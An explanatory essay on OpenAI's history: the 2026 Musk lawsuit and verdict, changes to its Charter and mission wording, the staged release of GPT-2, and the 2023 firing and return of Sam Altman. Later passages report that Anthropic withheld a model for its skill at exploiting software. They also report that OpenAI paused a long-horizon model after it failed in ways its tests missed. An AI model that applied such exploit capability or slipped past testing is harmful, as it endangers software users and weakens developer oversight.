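In Musk's version, he gave $38 million to a charity and its managers turned it into a business. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, told jurors that OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit and left the nonprofit as a shell. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Molo added that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before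 the trial and mostly made grants instead of doing AI research. He compared its large endowment to the money a bank robber leaves in the vault.

OpenAI said nobody ever promised that it would stay a nonprofit. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk's gifts came without conditions, that he had taken part in many discussions of a for-profit, and that no document supported his account. OpenAI attributed the lawsuit to Musk's failure to get control and to his interest in xAI, the rival company he started in 2023. In an early email in The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of trial documents, Musk told Altman that he did not want to fund something that might go in "the wrong direction". A court might well not have treated that worry as a condition of his gifts.

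The most awkward exhibit for OpenAI was Brockman's private journal from November 2017, which Musk's lawyers had quoted in a filing before the trial. In it Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (They used "b-corp" loosely for a public benefit corporation.) He thought Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be wrong, even "pretty morally bankrupt".

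OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts. It said that Musk was then demanding a commitment to the nonprofit as a condition of further support, and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave one, so nobody lied. The longer text supports this reading of the first remark, in which Brockman seems to be telling himself not to make a promise he might break. It gives less support on the second, in which he expected to be accused of dishonesty and thought the accusation would be correct. But Musk's filing had cut that sentence short. In the full sentence, Brockman wrote that they had not been honest about still wanting the for-profit "just without him", which makes the offense excluding Musk rather than seeking a profit.

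Musk's filing also quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic, but omitted that he said this while asking how to turn it into a company. On the whole, the documents are hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that he defended the nonprofit on principle. They also suggest that OpenAI's account of a candid, shared decision is oversimplified.

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The time limit was three years, and as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, the jurors evidently believed that Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before suing. This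 somewhat weakens his claim that the others changed OpenAI without his knowledge.

The verdict does not settle whether anyone broke a promise. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so the court never decided whether the founders' emails had created a charitable trust, whether the restructuring violated it, or whether anyone had unjustly enriched himself. Most legal analysts had expected Musk to lose, according to Kahn, but their prediction does not resolve those questions.

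Both sides nevertheless claimed support for their own stories. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the finding. As of early December 2026, no ruling on an appeal had been reported.

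### The argument from capital

OpenAI's defense of its changes in structure depends on the claim that the mission requires capital. The whole argument is something like this:

1. The mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, and being a nonprofit was only a means to it.
2. To achieve this, OpenAI has to build AGI itself, or at least stay near the front.
3. Staying near the front costs billions of dollars.
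4. Donors will not give billions, but investors will.
5. Therefore, letting investors profit serves the mission.

There is decent evidence that the founders saw nonprofit status as a means to an end. Altman's first email treated it as one possible arrangement, Musk soon suggested another, and the announcement didn't promise to keep it forever. But they chose it because they thought financial obligations would distract a lab from doing good, and investors bring such obligations. Changing the structure could therefore make the mission less likely to succeed, even if its wording stayed the same. OpenAI's answer in 2019 was that the profit cap and the nonprofit's control would keep the pressure in check. That answer depends on those safeguards, so it matters that OpenAI later replaced the company that had them.

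I don't expect people to disagree much about the cost of frontier AI. Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all thought it would take billions of dollars, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

The objection is that OpenAI did not yet need billions. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted at most $12 million for hardware over the next year, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs. That November Brockman wrote in his journal that the upper bound for 2018 was $150 million and that more money would not make OpenAI move faster. The billions were a forecast that depended on how fast OpenAI meant to go and whom it meant to beat.

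The claim about donors is probably true, though OpenAI did not test it thoroughly. Brockman proposed the for-profit in July 2017, before any major campaign for donations. After the talks with Musk collapsed, he and Sutskever thought a serious fundraising effort could bring in hundreds of millions, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. One potential donor disliked the for-profit plan and may have offered more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. By January 2018, Brockman reported an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Gifts on this scale might have paid for a few more years as a nonprofit, but they seem unlikely to have reached $10 billion. Musk told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that number.

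The argument depends mainly on the premise that OpenAI has to build AGI itself. According to the Charter, a lab that only advocates for safety, without being at the cutting edge, would have too little influence. The founders also feared what DeepMind would do if it had no serious competitor. But a new competitor can speed up a race, and the Charter lists a race without time for safety precautions among its concerns. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free. He took this as a reason to find more money, but it is equally a reason to publish less or to do something other than compete. The premise is also untestable, and in Schein's account, members can only confirm such beliefs to one another.

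Even if all four premises are true, they justify only some return for investors. They don't establish how large that return should be, who should control the company or how much its executives should own. In a 2022 draft of a message to Musk, which OpenAI published, the writer saw no alternative to the capped-profit structure that would raise enough money and still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". The writer also mentioned that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. Three years later OpenAI adopted a different structure, which it defends with the same argument. Since more computing power is always useful, the argument could justify another change just as easily.

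In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) attributed OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, made while its revenue was relatively small, to a belief in "universal prosperity". The fear of concentrated power was a reason to start a nonprofit in 2015 and to object to Musk's terms in 2017. In 2026, Altman gave it as a reason to put AI in as many people's hands as possible, which a company selling AI would also want to do for commercial reasons.

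### What the later versions leave out

OpenAI once made an exception to the premise that it must build AGI itself. In its Charter, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI repeated the promise in 2019, adding that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if investors got nothing. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, cites the clause and the profit cap as evidence that the company had set up its incentives well.

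Altman's principles of April 2026 omit the Charter's promise to step aside. In the closest passage, he writes that he expects OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI no longer promises to step aside. That may be slightly too strong, because the Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI seems to have stopped repeating the promise without formally withdrawing it. In the April post, Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not mention the clause.

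The promise was always vague. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough, and the promise left the details to case-by-case agreements. Still, leaving it out changes the lesson of the founding story, because it removes a limit on OpenAI's need for capital. The promise meant that OpenAI would raise money to compete but was prepared to let a careful rival finish first.

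OpenAI has also changed the official wording of its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the latest version no longer contained the word "safely", and connected this with the restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the versions year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut nearly everything except one sentence, on ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter had defined the mission in almost the same words since 2018, which weakens the evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed. But the Charter also discusses safety at length, which the one-sentence version does not.

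The word "safely" has also disappeared from the founding announcement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", still under the date December 11, 2015. The drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged three days before the launch did not include "safely", so somebody apparently added it on purpose. Whoever removed it may only have been tidying an awkward phrase.

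## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's founders had expected to publish less of their research as AI became more capable. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version because it worried that people would misuse it. It released the full version nine months later. People have since told this story as an example of responsibility, publicity-seeking, needless alarm, and how OpenAI releases its products today.

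### From February to November

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages. The model could continue an opening passage in the same style for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. It sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training.

In its announcement of February 14, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company listed the malicious uses it could imagine. People might generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI therefore withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It released the rest in steps:

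| Month in 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A paper on the effects of the release, and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated paper and a better detector |

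Staged release means publishing a model in steps like these, usually from smaller to larger versions, while watching for misuse. In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced staged release in a May update, together with a plan to share the larger versions with selected research partners. In November, though, OpenAI wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a paper that OpenAI published with its partners, also described the February decision as the start of a staged release. The difference between these later accounts and the February announcement matters for an argument that broke out in 2025.

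### "Too dangerous to release"

Most people know a shorter version, in which OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. This version appeared in the headlines of The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019), and *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model* (2026) repeated it.

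The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications", called the decision an experiment, and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many groups did so at first and to give people time to discuss what such systems might do.

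OpenAI had said that it was unsure whether GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and that it wanted time, so the uneventful release in November does not show that waiting was a mistake. The outcome would make OpenAI look foolish if it had declared the model too dangerous.

OpenAI was partly responsible for the press version of the story. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, writes that OpenAI gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration of the model. In a tweet quoted by The Next Web, language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had.

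Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained the approach on the day of the announcement, in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He compared OpenAI to a company whose lawn mower sometimes leaks oil, and said most such companies would not "lead their press strategy" with the leak. OpenAI led with the risks because journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, and Clark hoped a better discussion would follow. Most of the coverage was about the decision to withhold the model.

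### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk, which had declined by mid-May, to the media attention. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

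This evidence has gaps. State-backed groups do not plan their operations on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Only OpenAI and its partners could use the full version before November, so the lack of misuse up to then does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed text generated by GPT-2. They used it to continue a *New York Times* article and first selected the best results by hand. In August OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers had judged such articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real ones.

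Kreps and McCain then ran a second study in which no one selected the stories by hand, which is closer to how a spammer would work. For each of the three larger versions, a program cleaned up 300 generated stories about North Korea, and 200 people each read one. Their ratings of how believable, accurate and clear the story was were combined into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

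Many readers explained away the mistakes they noticed, and nobody said that the story might not have a human author. One reader, though, objected that a story made no sense because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited this as a reason to release the full model. The larger increase was between the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters, and OpenAI had already released the latter when Kreps and McCain wrote up the study in October. A weakness of staged release is that it makes it easy to compare each version only with the previous one, so a developer could make a series of small increases without ever deciding whether the total increase was acceptable.

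Text from GPT-2 was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's best detector was about 95 percent accurate on text from the full model, in tests where half the passages came from people. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, a detector that correctly classified 95 percent of both human and GPT-2 posts would catch 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 posts written by people. OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

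Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models wrote propaganda mostly consistent with each ideology, so this kind of misuse was possible even though nobody had seen it happen.

These findings do not clearly support release. Readers believed the text, detectors were not good enough, and extremists could have adapted the model. The better arguments for release were that people had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as completing computer code, and that anyone motivated enough could build a similar model anyway.

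The evidence also came from OpenAI and partner organizations that needed its permission to use the larger versions. Under the standard agreement, partners had to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The partners still published findings that made GPT-2 look risky, which suggests that OpenAI did not use this power to hide bad news.

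### What replication did to the plan

By August, OpenAI had talked with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. That month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy would no longer stop anyone motivated enough.

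The staged release worked only as long as others cooperated, and for a while many did. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his own replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models, kept some of its models private. A team at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington also released Grover, a model that generates fake news, in stages. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2.

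The staged release gave OpenAI perhaps six months, plus some goodwill from other labs. It is hard to say how useful the extra time was. It allowed some valuable research on detecting generated text and on how readily people believe it, but there is little evidence that the public became more skeptical in that time, which was one of OpenAI's hopes.

### Precedent, stunt or false alarm

People who considered the release a responsible precedent cared more about the example than about GPT-2 itself. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said on the day of the announcement that labs had withheld results before, but he thought it was new to do so openly out of concern about misuse and to try to make that a norm. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described a dinner that OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, held a few weeks later. The guests played the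 review panel of an imaginary technology company and debated whether to publish a piece of research. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought that staging achieved little in this case because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might still be a useful precedent.

Others, including some AI researchers, thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that the big news stories appeared at the same moment as OpenAI's announcement and concluded that OpenAI had probably orchestrated them. Clark's lawn mower more or less confirms this. OpenAI also had reasons to want attention, since the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and OpenAI unveiled its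 capped-profit company the following month.

It is less plausible that OpenAI made up the danger, though it could have been sincerely worried and still have enjoyed the headlines. Lipton himself agreed that the technology posed some risk to society and had thought so since 2015. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) noted that one of the people most involved in the decision was the lead author of a well-known paper on malicious uses of AI. This was Brundage, who had been worried about misuse before GPT-2. GPT-2 was also impressive by the standards of the time. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), remembered searching the output of a 2016 dialogue system for a single plausible sentence, and was shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

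The third view is that GPT-2 was a false alarm. In 2019 The Gradient's open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged OpenAI to release it, arguing that people would learn to distrust generated text as they had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop. The alarm looked still more excessive by 2024, when, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, anyone could train a comparable model from scratch for about $20. In a retrospective that Willison quotes, Clark compared the episode to investing, where you can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. He was conceding an error about when the harm would come, without conceding that there was nothing to worry about.

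### The 2025 dispute

In March 2025 OpenAI told the story again in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. It used the story to explain iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive systems widely so that OpenAI and society can learn from their use. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world.
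2. If that were true, the only way to prepare would be to practice, by treating today's weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".
3. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2.
4. OpenAI now thinks that AI improves gradually, with the first AGI as one point in a series.
5. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing systems helps with safety.

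Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected that this was rewriting history. He wrote that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. He wrote that none of that caution depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

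The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage on this. The announcement discusses spam, impersonation and fake news but does not mention a sudden leap. It quotes the prediction in OpenAI's Charter that safety concerns would reduce publishing, and adds that such concerns "may grow over time", which sounds like a gradual process. On the day of the announcement, six years before the argument, Brundage criticized the idea that AI would be no big deal "until it suddenly is a huge deal" and saw growing evidence of a "more sort of gradual world".

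But Brundage wrote the announcement with six colleagues, who may have had other views. OpenAI is also right that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. The announcement calls the decision an experiment that might serve as a case study, and in November OpenAI hoped that the test case would help developers of "future powerful models". But one can rehearse for more powerful systems without expecting them to arrive suddenly, and the 2025 post conflates these two ideas. The sudden leap seems to be a reason OpenAI added later, like the Quaker explanation at Cadbury.

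The word "outsized" also depends on hindsight. GPT-2 seemed quite powerful in February 2019, when OpenAI thought some of its samples were close to human quality and nobody had seen what people would do with such a system. It looks weak next to any model OpenAI sells now.

Brundage overstated his case too. In February, OpenAI had not promised any further releases, so its approach resembled iterative deployment only from May. OpenAI also published four sizes of one design in 2019, while iterative deployment means releasing one new system after another. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor. That describes the four sizes of GPT-2 fairly well, but OpenAI's later systems could differ much more from their predecessors.

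Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also thought GPT-2 was an example of iterative deployment. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argued that the purpose of iterative deployment is to test whether a model is harmless while you can still switch it off, and that OpenAI had done exactly this. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI let anyone download the smaller versions and could not take them back. It could only have withheld the next size.

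Mowshowitz's article also quotes what appears to be an earlier version of OpenAI's post, in which OpenAI called its caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release the model". The post now reads "outsized" and "initially didn't release". The second change corrects an error, since OpenAI did eventually release GPT-2. The earlier wording omitted that release, which is the part of the story that most resembles OpenAI's current policy.

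Brundage cared about the history because he thought the post used it to set up a burden of proof under which people who worry are alarmists, and OpenAI should "just keep shipping" unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The post does, however, state that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that OpenAI might restrict some future systems to trusted users. But GPT-2 is the only release it presents as too cautious, and it gives no example of too little caution. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

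### What remains of the practice

OpenAI has largely stopped publishing its best models in ascending sizes. It offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as an online service, so users could send it text without getting a copy of the model. This has an advantage over the 2019 approach, because a company that runs the model itself can block a user or withdraw the service. According to The Decoder, the industry as a whole preferred to test models, add safeguards and then release them.

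OpenAI's condition for withholding a model has also become more flexible. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for potentially catastrophic dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new rules OpenAI might release a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks, though mass-produced persuasive text had been a large part of the worry about GPT-2.

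The clause about rivals has a precedent in the GPT-2 release. In May 2019 OpenAI justified publishing the 355-million-parameter version partly by saying that many others could already train something similar. This is reasonable for any single decision, since withholding a model doesn't protect anyone if others can already get one like it. But if every lab reasons this way, the least cautious lab determines what they all release.

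OpenAI still watches models in limited use and stops when something goes wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This resembles OpenAI's caution in 2019 more than the wide releases that "iterative deployment" usually refers to, but OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The term now covers both releasing a system so that the public can help find its faults and withholding it while OpenAI finds them.

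### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model was very good at breaking into software. It gave access to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so that they could find and fix weaknesses first. Journalists immediately remembered GPT-2, partly because Clark and Dario Amodei had worked on the GPT-2 announcement before they co-founded Anthropic.

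Skeptics can argue that the same people raised a false alarm over GPT-2 in 2019, while supporters can cite the staged release as a precedent for caution. The outcome with GPT-2 is weak evidence about Mythos, since the two models posed different kinds of risk and had very different abilities.

The largest difference is the evidence the developers had when they decided. OpenAI listed misuses it could imagine, while Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes outside evidence from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute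 that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Some people still suspected marketing. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected the caution was warranted this time. A commenter on AbuAssar's (2026) Hacker News thread, *GPT-2*, thought the excuse was better in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent machine-written text would do to society. That is a fair defense of OpenAI but a weak criticism of Anthropic, whose case depended on tests of hacking ability rather than guesses about social effects.

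The commercial motive was stronger in 2026 than in 2019. OpenAI's partners had signed a noncommercial research agreement, whereas Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge them afterwards. Anthropic's restricted access therefore also introduced a product to some very large customers.

The two releases are most alike in that neither company could expect to hold back the capability for long. Other groups reproduced GPT-2 within months, and in 2026 some people feared that freely downloadable models would match Mythos within half a year. But a software company can use six months to repair a specific flaw before attackers find it. In 2019 OpenAI wanted the public to become more skeptical of what it read, but had no comparable way to achieve this.

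## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI had told investors and the public since 2019 that its nonprofit board controlled the company. On November 17, 2023, the board used that power to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats. People have told this as a story about a reckless board, a plot by AI safety advocates, a staff that saved its company, or directors who could not trust their chief executive.

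### Five days

The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In the statement OpenAI (2023) published that Friday, they said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their oversight. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures.

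On Sunday, November 19, Altman returned to the office on a visitor's badge. *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* describes negotiations over his return, for which Altman had set a 5 p.m. deadline. The deadline passed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman and Brockman.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it too and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. On Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. The new board consisted of software executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

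### Who tells which version

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, portrays the board as rash. Testifying in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he called the firing "amateur city" and said a director should have contacted him beforehand, according to Courthouse News. He also said he could not get a clear explanation from the directors. The American Bazaar reports that he suspected "jealousies" and felt he had to be the adult in the room.

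Journalists were the first to call Altman's firing a coup. SiliconANGLE used the word in its headline on the first day, and Fortune (2023) later described Toner, McCauley and Sutskever as "coup plotters". The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* presented the firing as a clash over belief. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy explored a similar idea when she questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. She asked about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, also associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

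Employees told the third version during the crisis. Murati and others posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". When Altman came back, Brockman published a selfie with cheering staff and the words "We are so back".

Toner and McCauley tell the fourth version, in which the board was doing its job. In video testimony, Toner attributed the removal to a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, not to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Musk's lawyers also used this version because they wanted the court to remove Altman.

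### The case against Altman

In his deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo containing much of the case against Altman. It began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

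The evidence in the memo was mostly secondhand. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo included an allegation that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told Sutskever this after a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He said it did not occur to him to check with several other people named in the memo. He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them but did not know whether anyone did.

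One section concerned a disagreement over whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through an internal safety review. Sutskever admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed it. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his mind about the matter, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati testified at the trial that Altman told different people opposite things and at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony makes the memo more credible but does not independently confirm it, because she was also the memo's main source. Toner's complaint about oversight is more independent, since she had dealt with Altman as a director. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned about the release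 of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so readers may want to give her testimony less weight.

Altman denied being dishonest. He told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe.

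The rash-board version and the duty version conflict mainly over the secrecy of the process. If Altman was as manipulative as Sutskever thought, warning him would have given him time to stop the board. If he wasn't, the directors fired him without hearing answers that might have changed their minds. They could have reduced that risk by interviewing the other people mentioned in the memo, though each interview would have made a leak more likely. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

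### Was it about safety?

Sutskever's deposition gives some support to the coup version. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of departures. He rejected the word "planning" because removing Altman had not seemed feasible before. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a more organized effort, in which he collected evidence for about a year.

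The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend after the firing. Sutskever recalled almost two years later that Anthropic had proposed to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, and Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Even if his memory is accurate, the talks do not show that the directors fired Altman to bring about a merger.

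The directors do not look much like a faction. Sutskever had not spoken often with Toner or McCauley that year. In October, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He had discussed her removal from the board with Altman and at one point supported it. Within a few weeks, Sutskever, who started the move against Altman, voted with Toner to remove him.

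Toner and Sutskever both said honesty was the main reason for the firing, and OpenAI's review later found that worries about product safety had not led to it. But Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever also called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". These accounts are compatible, because a director could think that no current product was dangerous and still not want someone she distrusted running a company trying to build AGI. Safety was probably part of why candor mattered so much to this board, even if no particular safety dispute caused the firing.

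### What WilmerHale found and what OpenAI published

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and said the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

Each version of the story can draw on the summary of WilmerHale's review. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, so "coup" is a poor word for the firing. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important people or a chance for Altman to respond. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board can have good reasons to fire someone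 without being obliged to, so this does not show that the firing was unjustified.

WilmerHale also judged that the board's November 17 statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, which means the directors acted because they thought Altman was not candid with them. The summary does not state whether they were right. It also leaves a small contradiction unexplained. The directors had described a "deliberative review process" in their statement, but WilmerHale found that they had made no full inquiry.

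OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor told reporters on a call that the review had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith", a phrase missing from the published summary. The summary also gives no examples of what Altman supposedly said or concealed, and does not mention Sutskever's memo.

Taylor and Summers made up the committee that oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2023). Altman had proposed both of them, and they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back. They therefore owed their seats to his return while overseeing an inquiry into whether his removal had been justified. That does not show that they influenced the findings, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Publishing the report would have let outsiders judge whether their connection to Altman's return mattered.

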